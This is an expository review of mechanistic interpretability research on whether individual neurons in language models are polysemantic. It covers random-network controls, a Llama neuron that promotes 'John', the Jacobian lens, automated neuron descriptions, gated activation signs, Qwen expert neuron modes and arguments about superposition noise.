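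For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

That control suggests where the high scores come from. Even a random network usually gives similar activations to two occurrences of "nature", because both start from the same vector. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that token, and such a feature is very easy to describe. To check this, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens in its top examples:

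H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activation that fall on each token. A feature that fires on only one token has H = 0, while one that fires equally on 50 has H = ln 50, or about 3.9. In the trained models, H rose in later layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in later layers, so their features remained tied to a few tokens.

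Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control in 2023. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others, which they could not sensibly interpret, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as computer code. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training had given the original model's activations more structure than the text alone would.

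In both controls, random networks produced features for single tokens. The controls differ mainly on whether a scoring method can detect that features that depend on context are missing. The 2025 study suggests that model size explains part of the difference, since its random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low and the gap with trained models narrowed at larger sizes. It also used automated scores on the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues inspected features of MLP activations by hand. A person looking for context-dependent features will notice their absence, but an average score can stay high if simple features score well.

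This most weakens the part of the case for features that relies on descriptions of their inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found the largest advantage in early layers, and some of that advantage could come from features that respond to individual tokens. The evidence from outputs, such as the base64 features' effects on the next token, is harder to dismiss because the autoencoder never receives the logits during training.

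This objection also applies much less to circuit tests. A random network has no real tendency to predict "is" after "The teacher", so m(M) and m(∅) would be nearly equal and faithfulness would be meaningless. In these tests, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as features.

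## A Llama-3.1-8B neuron that adds one word for unrelated prompts

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The right word in both cases is "John", and the neuron pushes the model towards that word by adding "John" to the residual stream. Someone who compared only the two subjects, and not what the neuron adds, would probably call it polysemantic.

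Shone and Dunlap published this example in November 2026, in a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, as part of their argument for judging neurons by their outputs as well as their inputs. Neuron 10436 of the same model may be a similar case, helping to write a 7 in both sums and years.

### One word or two concepts

Under the definitions given at the start, whether neuron 2760 is polysemantic depends on what counts as a concept. If the password program and the Gospel writer are distinct concepts, the neuron might well qualify even under the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues, since removing it should make "John" less likely in both contexts. If the concept is "the next word is probably John", the neuron has only one concept.

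A practical reason to prefer the second description is that neuron 2760 raises a word that is right in both contexts, so the rest of the model has nothing to cancel. In the worked example, neuron A raised "tablespoon" even during a chess game, and the rest of the model had to correct for it. Later layers can also use neuron 2760's output without identifying which John it responded to.

Two prompts are very few. A useful test would include questions about the fourth Gospel that have a different answer, such as what language it was written in, and questions about other people called John, such as Lennon. If the neuron fired on the Lennon questions but not on the language question, that would support the description based on the next word.

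### Reading an output vector with the J-lens

Logit weights leave out what later layers do with a neuron's output vector. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which also estimates those later effects. The method comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study of which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ on token t, and h_final,t′ the residual stream after the last layer on token t′. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Its entries give the change in each coordinate of h_final,t′ for a small change in each coordinate of h_ℓ,t. The J-lens averages this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

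J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

It then uses this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers. For any vector v at layer ℓ,

lens(v) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ v))

where W_U turns the final residual stream into logits, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Sorting the vocabulary by the result gives a list of the words that v tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. To read a neuron, one puts its output vector in place of v. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the result would depend only on the direct path, as logit weights do.

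In an invented example, the residual stream has two coordinates, which W_U converts directly into the scores of "John" and "Monday". Later layers leave both coordinates in place, but also add twice the second coordinate to the first. Ignoring the rescaling, the scores for an output vector w = (0, −1) and its opposite are:

| Vector | "John", direct path | "Monday", direct path | "John", J-lens | "Monday", J-lens |
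|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −w | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

By the direct path, −w looks like a vector for "Monday". With the later layers included, its main effect is to raise "John".

Averaging over prompts is meant to remove effects that depend on something peculiar to a single prompt. It removes most of them, but it can also hide a real role that occurs in few contexts. Suppose a vector raises "John" by 1 in all text and "checkmate" by 5 only in chess texts, which make up 2% of the prompts. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so "John" ranks far higher, even though the effect on "checkmate" is larger in chess texts.

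The J-lens also covers only single-token words, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. In the last few layers, they mostly reflect the predicted next token. Llama's layers are numbered 0 to 31, so only three come after layer 28. The reading for neuron 2760 should therefore be fairly reliable, but it probably reflects a word the model is about to produce more than any idea of a person called John.

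Other neurons may need more caution. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the J-lens average. Their preliminary fix clusters the residual stream vectors at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, the new version more reliably recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

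### Why the automated description leaves out "John"

The word "John" doesn't appear in the neuron's automated description, which comes from a database by the research organisation Transluce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every MLP neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

The researchers collected the passages with the most extreme activations from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They then gave a version of GPT-4o-mini 10 to 20 of these passages, with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, and had it generate a description. They repeated this 25 times for each neuron and activation sign, and kept the description that scored best on OpenAI's simulation test, in which a second model predicts the neuron's activations from the description.

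This can work well when the common factor is in the highlighted text. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, the passages included a notice to shareholders, a Russian explanation of data sets, a software bug report and an Italian text about dark matter. One proposed description was about technical terms and another about stability and reliability. Of the five descriptions that Choi and colleagues display, four scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The other, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86, so the neuron was apparently responding to the letters "ab" rather than to the subjects of the passages.

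The common factor for neuron 2760 is the next word. To make the model output "John", the neuron has to be active on the token before it, so that token is the one highlighted. GPT-4o-mini could find the pattern only by comparing what follows the highlighted tokens, and only in passages that continue with "John".

The scoring may add to the difficulty because the model that predicts activations is a version of Llama, which processes text from left to right. It has to predict each token's activation without access to the next token, so a correct description such as "fires just before 'John'" could score badly whenever the model failed to predict "John".

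Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that this weakness is common. They sampled 80 neurons from each layer of the same Llama model, 2,560 in all, and compared descriptions written from activating passages with descriptions written from the tokens that a neuron promotes or suppresses. Each description faced two tests:

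- For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if average activation was higher on the first five.
- For outputs, the researchers forced the neuron to a high activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other neurons chosen at random. The description passed if a judge model could pick out the right set of continuations, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

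Descriptions written from activating passages did better on the input test and worse on the output test, in some comparisons by 15 to 30 percentage points. The Transluce descriptions followed the same pattern. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. In one example, a feature was active mainly on text about business competition and promoted the idea of war. Describing the feature requires both facts, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

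Likewise, "adds 'John'" describes neuron 2760's output better than a list of topics would, but it doesn't specify which of the many contexts that call for "John" activate this neuron.

Choi and colleagues noticed that some neurons described as biblical in their database fired on text unrelated to the Bible, and they suggested superposition as a possible cause. A shared output word might also explain this. A neuron that adds "John" could easily get a biblical description and still fire on text about password cracking, without any superposition.

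### Positive and negative activations

Neuron 2760 adds "John" through negative activations. Shone and Dunlap report that its gate is open (has a positive reading) only when its activation is negative. When the neuron fires strongly, it therefore subtracts its output vector w, which is the same as adding −w, and −w promotes "John".

The sign is easy to get wrong. Llama's rescaling step doesn't change a vector's sign, so replacing w with −w flips the sign of every J-lens score before the softmax and reverses the word ranking. Someone who applied the lens to w would find "John" near the bottom and might wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses it.

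The neuron's positive activations are all weak and occur only with the gate closed, when the gate and up readings are both negative. If the up reading is −4, a gate reading of 3 gives an activation of about −11.4, while a negative gate reading gives at most about 1.1. A tool that listed only the highest positive activations would show this weak activity and leave out the neuron's main role.

The evidence from older models doesn't have this problem. Pythia, GPT-2 and Anthropic's one-layer model have ungated neurons, whose activations are never negative with ReLU and never below about −0.17 with GELU. Their strong activations are therefore all positive, so neuron 111 and the neuron for citations and Korean are as mixed as they seemed. The risk only affects gated models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, where ranking activations by absolute size mixes the two signs and looking only at positive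 activations misses the negative ones.

A gated neuron's activation can be positive when its gate and input values are both positive or both negative, so a list of positive activations can mix the two cases. Gerstner and Schütze examined an "again" neuron in OLMo-7B whose connection with "again" was clear only when both values were negative. When both were positive, its strongest activation was on "door" before "often", and the next strongest was on the end of "volcanoes" before "body".

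The neuron's most common state occurs mostly before adverbs other than "again". The activation is negative in this state, so the neuron lowers the score of "again" where a different adverb usually comes next. Gerstner and Schütze considered this state not obviously related to "again", but it could share one role with the state that has two negative readings, helping the model choose between "again" and its competitors. The two states together make up 85% of the neuron's activations. Ablating the neuron separately in each state would test this interpretation.

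In other neurons, the meanings of the two signs are clearly related. Choi and colleagues show a neuron that activates positively on the "eastern" Sierra, beers from the east coast and a timestamp in US Eastern time, and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. But the two meanings can be unrelated, so it matters whether a researcher counts neurons or signs. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Cammarata counts each sign as a separate unit when estimating that about 90% have one main job. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one per sign, would count as two successes.

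The description of neuron 2760 probably leaves out "John" because Choi and colleagues wrote it from the neuron's inputs. Mixed signs can't explain the omission, because they described each sign separately.

### How often a neuron adds two concepts at once

Neuron 2760 could be an unusually clear example, so Shone and Dunlap sampled cases more widely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of those cases. They also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off, rather than relying on word lists alone.

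A neuron's output vector is fixed. If the vector promoted two unrelated groups of words, as neuron A's does with "Nf3" and "tablespoon", it would promote both every time the neuron fired with the same sign. A low rate of double contributions therefore suggests that few output vectors in the sample promoted unrelated groups of words.

A finding that each neuron has one meaning on any given token is much weaker than a finding that it has the same meaning on all tokens. For example, a gated neuron might add "John" when its activation is negative and "Monday" when it is positive. It would pass the test on every token because it would never add both at once, even though it has two unrelated roles.

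A neuron can add only one concept and still fire on unrelated text. If the output vector of neuron 111 in Pythia-70M promoted a single concept, the neuron would add that concept on both "prime factors" and "Schönhe". Its output would be coherent, but it would probably be useless or harmful to the prediction in at least one of those contexts. The John example is convincing because "John" is the right word both times, which is a stricter requirement than adding only one concept.

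Later layers may also use the same vector differently in different contexts. The J-lens would tend to miss this for the same reason it missed "checkmate" in the chess example. Tigges and colleagues account for this more directly by defining a neuron's roles according to how other components drive it and use its output.

Mixed neurons could account for 1% of cases and still be more than 1% of neurons. Suppose that in a text, 900 single-concept neurons fire 100 times each and 100 mixed neurons fire 9 times each. The mixed neurons are 10% of the total but produce only 900 of the 90,900 firings, or about 1%. Mixing would therefore look much rarer in a sample of firings than in a sample of neurons.

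Showing that neuron 2760 has a single meaning would require sampling its firings across the whole activation range, for both signs, and checking that removing the neuron weakens "John" each time. The low rate of double contributions makes such a result more plausible for a typical neuron, but the test is still needed.

### Moving outputs between layers and tracing facts

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same in most layers. A vector for "John" would promote "John" whether it entered the residual stream in layer 20 or layer 28. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in different layers by their output vectors.

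The result seems at odds with the purpose of the J-lens, which is to correct for changes in representation between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the older method, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, gives uninterpretable readings in earlier layers. Both findings could hold if most of the change happens in early layers, or if vectors change enough to make the word list uninterpretable without losing their overall effect.

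They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. Neuron 2760 is therefore probably one of many that support the answer "John". Removing it might lower the word's score without changing the answer, so a test that only recorded whether answers were right or wrong could miss its effect.

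This finding suggests that individual neurons can be readable even when a fact is spread over many of them. Earlier researchers often took such spread as a sign that the neurons would be hard to interpret.

### Using neurons to detect harmful text

A neuron that adds a single word can still be a poor detector of a text's subject. If neuron 2760 fired on 100 passages about password cracking and 100 about the Gospel, only half of its activations would be correct for someone using it to detect hacking. Using neurons as detectors therefore tests how specific their inputs are, which the search for double contributions does not.

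Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this with harmful text in open-weight models. Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. They chose neurons by their top examples, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The method needs no labelled examples or extra training.

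The chosen neurons changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. As detectors, they generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

That is good evidence that some neurons have inputs specific enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence about a typical neuron, because the selection favoured neurons that already looked relevant. The classifiers' advantage also doesn't show that the neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron that responded only to poisons would still miss most harmful text, such as text about fraud.

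## Qwen neurons with one main role and rare others

Shone and Dunlap judged the "John" neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, also looked at what drives a neuron and which later neurons use its output. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published their results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. They found that most of its neurons have a single role or one role that accounts for nearly all of their influence. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes.

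Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with gated neurons. In each MLP layer, a small router selects a few blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. The selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Another block, the shared expert, runs on every token.

### Grouping firings by circuit

For each passage that activates a neuron, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive the activation and which later neurons use the output. They then cluster these small circuits and call each cluster a mode. They treat the similarity of the texts as a secondary question because sorting by topic would probably put a football game in Denver and a ski holiday in Aspen in different groups, even if the Colorado neuron did the same thing in both.

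Some invented numbers for the Colorado neuron show how this can work. Each number measures how strongly another neuron takes part in the circuit:

| Passage | Driven by "US states" | Driven by "storms" | Used by "western cities" | Used by "storm damage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football game in Denver | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ski holiday in Aspen | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tornado warning in Oklahoma | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

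One way to compare two rows is to divide their dot product by the product of their lengths. For football and skiing this gives

(3×2 + 2×3) / (√13 × √13) = 12/13 ≈ 0.92

It gives 0 for the tornado warning paired with either of the other passages. The neuron therefore has two modes, although a reader might have sorted the passages into sport, travel and weather.

A neuron's modes still depend on how the clustering is done. The "John" neuron would be a hard case, because different inputs presumably activate it for the password program and for the Gospel, but its output is used the same way in both. It could have one mode or two, depending on how much weight the clustering gives to the inputs and to the use of the output.

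A neuron might respond to both Colorado and tornadoes because the words "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "ado", or because tornadoes are common on the plains of eastern Colorado. The pairing could also be an accident of training. If the neuron also responded to "avocado", the link would likely be spelling, and if it also responded to hailstorms in Kansas, the link would probably be weather.

A rare mode can still affect predictions where it occurs. If the neuron affects predictions about tornadoes as strongly as predictions about Denver, it is polysemantic even under the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues, although it has one dominant mode.

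### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on weak activations. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 expert neurons in a layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, according to inneratom-ai, a group that later repeated the test on other models. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would give the correct token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction.

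Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A neuron that activates weakly on many unrelated inputs may therefore have much less mixed effects than those weak activations suggest.

However, the test doesn't show whether a neuron has two strong roles, because it keeps both. If the Colorado neuron fires strongly on tornadoes, the test keeps those firings too. Neuron 111 in Pythia-70M could have passed a similar test in its own model while firing on both "prime factors" and "Schönhe".

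An average loss can also understate damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues use part of their study to restore the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, so the cut evidently harmed reasoning more than the 2.9% suggests. A gated neuron activates weakly when both of its readings are negative, so a rule that keeps only strong activations would also tend to discard the clearest part of the "again" neuron's role in OLMo-7B.

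Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B changed the model's predictions a lot. They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept, and the predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. This suggests that the model needed the weak activations, but that a fixed correction could replace much of what they contributed, which would be surprising if they carried many separate signals.

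However, when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked beyond a neuron's top activations, they found several coherent clusters of text. Some weak activations therefore follow a pattern, and a study of only strong activations will miss any role that appears only in weak ones. They also found that a transcoder feature that closely matches a neuron fires on only part of the text that activates the neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching feature fired about a third as often as its neuron.

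### Predicting and simulating a neuron

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Whether that rules out a second role depends on how rare the role is. Suppose that half the test passages activate the neuron, and that the description misses a share r of those but causes no other mistakes. Accuracy is then

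1 − r/2

An accuracy of 95% is compatible with r = 10%. If tornadoes made up 1% of the Colorado neuron's firings, a description that left them out would still be 99.5% accurate. The result is evidence against neurons having several equally common roles that the description misses, but not against their having rare extra roles.

Random text is also an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with Colorado. Cammarata tried a harder comparison, according to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his work. One AI agent described a neuron, and a second agent used only the description to write passages that should activate the neuron and similar passages that shouldn't. In a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the passages meant to activate them did so strongly, as did 11% of the similar passages meant not to. The 76% covers only descriptions the researchers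 could evaluate.

The near misses help catch descriptions that are too broad. But this test starts from the description, so it misses any role the description leaves out. For example, an agent told only about Colorado would not write about a tornado in Oklahoma. Tigges and colleagues' agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but this result has the same limit, because an agent needs to understand only a neuron's strongest trigger to write such text.

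The simulation test is more informative about mixed roles because it measures effects on the model. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the description, token by token, where the neuron fires strongly. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage:

share recovered = (L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_best)

Here L_ablated is the loss without the neuron, L_simulated is the loss with the predicted activations, and L_best is the lowest loss the procedure could have reached.

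In a hypothetical example, removing a neuron raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010, and the best possible simulation would lower it to 3.002. A simulation that recovers 73% of that 0.008 difference lowers the loss to about 3.004. This reverses only 58% of the full 0.010 increase, because even the best simulation would leave 0.002 of it.

If a neuron had two equally important roles and its description covered only one, the simulation could recover at most about half of the restorable damage. A figure of 73% therefore makes it unlikely that descriptions typically miss half of what their neurons do. The missing 27% could come from overlooked roles or from small errors in activation strength. A neuron with two roles can also score high if its description lists both, such as Colorado and tornadoes.

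### Growth into neighbouring meanings

Tigges and colleagues published their study as a companion to an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who also co-wrote the study. The essay offers recursive generalization as an explanation for neurons that still look mixed. Cammarata compares a neuron to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then grew to detect "diy", which contains them, and finally "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

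Each step in this chain is reasonable, but its two ends have nothing obvious in common. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" in a list of top examples would call the neuron polysemantic. They would be right under a definition based on activations, because the essay's explanation of why the neuron is mixed doesn't make its activation any less ambiguous.

The explanation still affects how researchers can search for a neuron's roles. If the roles develop from one another, a researcher who knows one can look for the others among related features, but this won't help if the model combines features only because they rarely occur together.

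The two accounts also make different predictions. On Cammarata's account, the neuron should start responding to "iy" first during training, then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". The finished neuron should also still respond to the intermediate inputs, unless it has since lost those responses. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow over training and says he has found this pattern everywhere he has looked.

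People are good at finding links, so a plausible chain between a neuron's triggers may not reflect how the neuron developed. Colorado can be linked to tornadoes through either spelling or weather, and a determined reader could probably link chess to recipes through instruction books. As a control, researchers could give annotators triggers from the same neuron and triggers drawn at random from different neurons, without saying which were which, and compare how often they found a plausible chain. Snapshots from training would be a better check, because the order in which triggers appear doesn't depend on anyone's imagination.

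Cammarata's own evidence comes partly from image models. DeepTech reports that he now thinks the famous neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces also activate it, as do some rising flames and jets of water, while rounded shapes suppress it. If he is right, people mistook a neuron for one shape for a neuron for two objects.

To test what happens when a network runs short of neurons, he also cut one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. According to DeepTech, neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, replaced neurons that had each detected a curve at a particular angle. If a shortage led to arbitrary mixing, the ten neurons would probably have combined unrelated shapes. Cammarata also trained a modified version of the network at sizes that differ by a factor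 of 300, and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car.

In small language models, a neuron's roles seem less clearly related. *DUNE* (2026) introduces a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits and illustrates it with three neurons from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in its family. Neuron 139 responds to web styling and conversational prose, neuron 331 to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Chemistry and biology are related, but it's harder to see why a neuron that responds to mathematical notation would also come to respond to everyday prose.

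Neuron 543 nevertheless got the highest automated interpretability score of the three, 0.93. These neurons were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common such mixtures are, but they suggest that coarser concepts are not the only result of a shortage.

The citations neuron in the one-layer model poses a similar problem, since no obvious path leads from academic references to Korean. Cammarata attributes the mixing in early models to several ordinary, mostly fixable faults, so his account of modern models doesn't depend on finding such a path. But this also means the neurons in early models can't count as evidence for recursive generalization.

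### What the estimate of 90% counts

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related roles. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main role for each sign.

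Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. A strict count would give this neuron several roles, and a looser count would give it one.

The type of threshold also affects how mixed a neuron looks. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one token in 1,000. A cut-off at the 97th percentile admits 30 tokens in every 1,000, and 29 of them are weak activations, so a sample of those tokens would make the neuron look mixed. A cut-off at half its maximum activation might leave only the strong firings. Cammarata is wary of using the same percentile for every neuron, which seems sensible because firing rates vary so much. But researchers who set a separate threshold for each neuron need to fix the rule before they read the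 examples, or they could lower the cut-off until just before the neuron starts to look mixed.

The tool can also make related roles look unrelated. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated roles were activations where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text. In the small samples of neurons he has examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. That figure includes neurons with several related roles, so it measures something different from the 90% figure.

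The estimate is far above the 1.7% from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL study, which Cammarata started. DeepTech points out that the two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and standards all changed. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from cleaner neurons and how much from better describers. Running the new agents on GPT-2 XL would help separate these two effects.

### How many neurons a model needs

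inneratom-ai's reply, from late November 2026, deals with the sparsity of the neurons more than their meaning. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched when they removed weak activations, so the 92.2% covers only the neurons in the chosen experts. Once inneratom-ai counts the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons in each layer, all of which stay on:

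(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Under the same assumption about the shared expert, that is about 550 neurons per layer instead of 832. The model could therefore do without many of the shared neurons on any given token.

This narrows the scope of the original result without contradicting it. Tigges and colleagues say their figure concerns expert neurons. But the original test gives no information about the shared expert's neurons, which one might expect to be among the most mixed because the shared expert runs on every kind of text.

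inneratom-ai also measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In each model, they looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose in every family of ordinary, or dense, models:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
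|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are large for anyone who hopes to read a whole computation neuron by neuron. Dense models also need a larger share of their neurons than the 7.8% for Qwen's experts. Part of the increase may come from the test, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes a 2.9% rise a tighter limit for them. That limit allows an extra 0.087 if the normal loss is 3.0, but only 0.058 if it is 2.0.

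The number of neurons a model uses on a token doesn't show whether those neurons are mixed. A model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear role, or ten that each have five. Cammarata's claim that neurons in larger networks become more specialised is compatible with a rising count, because a passage about a Volvo might then need separate neurons for cars, Swedish companies and Volvo itself.

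inneratom-ai's point about the router is more relevant to mixed roles. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. This was true only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When the researchers ignored the router and grouped the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from sorting the text beforehand.

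Neuron A from the worked example, which fires on both chess and recipes, shows how this could happen. If a router sent chess to neuron A's expert and recipes to another, the neuron would fire only on chess. Its input weights would still be as mixed as before, but the model would never use the mixture, and nothing would make "tablespoon" more likely in text about chess. The neuron would have one role in the running model, but largely because of the router, which matters when asking whether training gives each neuron a single meaning.

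A direct test would be to run an expert on tokens that the router normally sends elsewhere and see whether new triggers appear. inneratom-ai have not yet repeated their check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and they warn that the result may not hold for that model, because its router depends much less on which token it receives. Routing also can't explain the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router. inneratom-ai plan to test that estimate separately by labelling neurons.

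Their measure of selectivity also has a weakness. It would rate a neuron that fired on the Colorado place names "Denver", "Boulder" and "Aspen" as less selective than one that fired only on the word "bank", even if the second neuron responded to both financial banks and riverbanks.

### Interference noise

Linsefors uses theory to reach a conclusion close to Cammarata's. She expects a well-trained transformer near its full capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She uses "superposition" to mean storing extra features along almost perpendicular directions, since a space has room for many more of these than it has dimensions.

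Her main argument concerns noise. Two random directions of length 1 in a space of D dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√D in size. If k other features are active at strength 1, the reading of any one feature is typically off by

√(k/D)

With D = 4,096 and k = 100, the error is about 0.16, which is tolerable when the feature has strength 1. But if each of 30 layers added an independent error of this size and nothing removed it, the total error would be √30 times as large, or about 0.86, which is nearly as large as the signal.

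A neuron with a single role can stop errors from building up, because its threshold can block a reading of 0.16 and let a reading of 1 through. If the neurons combine many features, the layer adds noise instead of removing it. *Circuits in Superposition 2* studies this problem in a toy model, where one large network has to run many small circuits without enough neurons to give each circuit its own. Computing this way over several layers produces more noise than storing features does, which limits how much the network can compute. Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile.

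She also argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons for each coordinate. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree that the narrow residual stream causes interference. They argue that even with perfect features, components that never act together could appear strongly connected. But they also treat neurons as polysemantic and superposition as something models exploit, so they disagree with her only about the neurons.

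Noise limits superposition among neurons but doesn't prevent it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* constructs a single MLP layer that checks, for every pair among m features, whether both are present. The number of neurons it needs grows roughly as m^(2/3). For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, while 1,000^(2/3) is only 100, although the formula leaves out factors that could make the actual number of neurons much larger. The layer's outputs are correct to within a small error even when its input features are already in superposition.

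Building a solution by hand doesn't show that training would find it. One trained network seemed to be an example of training doing so, computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to noise in the residual stream that mixed the inputs into the target answers. The advantage disappeared without this mixing. This removes a piece of evidence against Linsefors, though a toy network's failure to use superposition is weak evidence about a large language model.

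Linsefors's remaining argument comes from adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which breaks a model's weights into simpler components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied VPD to a small language model, and Linsefors notes that it found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. If the count is right, those layers did not have to fit in more components than they had neurons. But her claim is about models near their full capacity, and a model with more neurons than active components may not be near it. The count also depends on how finely VPD divides the weights.

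The noise argument is weakest for two-word phrases. Only one such phrase can end at each position in the text, so neurons shared between phrases would produce little of the interference that Linsefors describes. If MLP neurons use superposition anywhere, early layers that recognise phrases are a likely place.

Even if Linsefors is right about every layer, some neurons could have several roles without superposition, like the mixed neuron in Bricken and colleagues' toy model. The Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes could have arisen the same way, or from a shared spelling.
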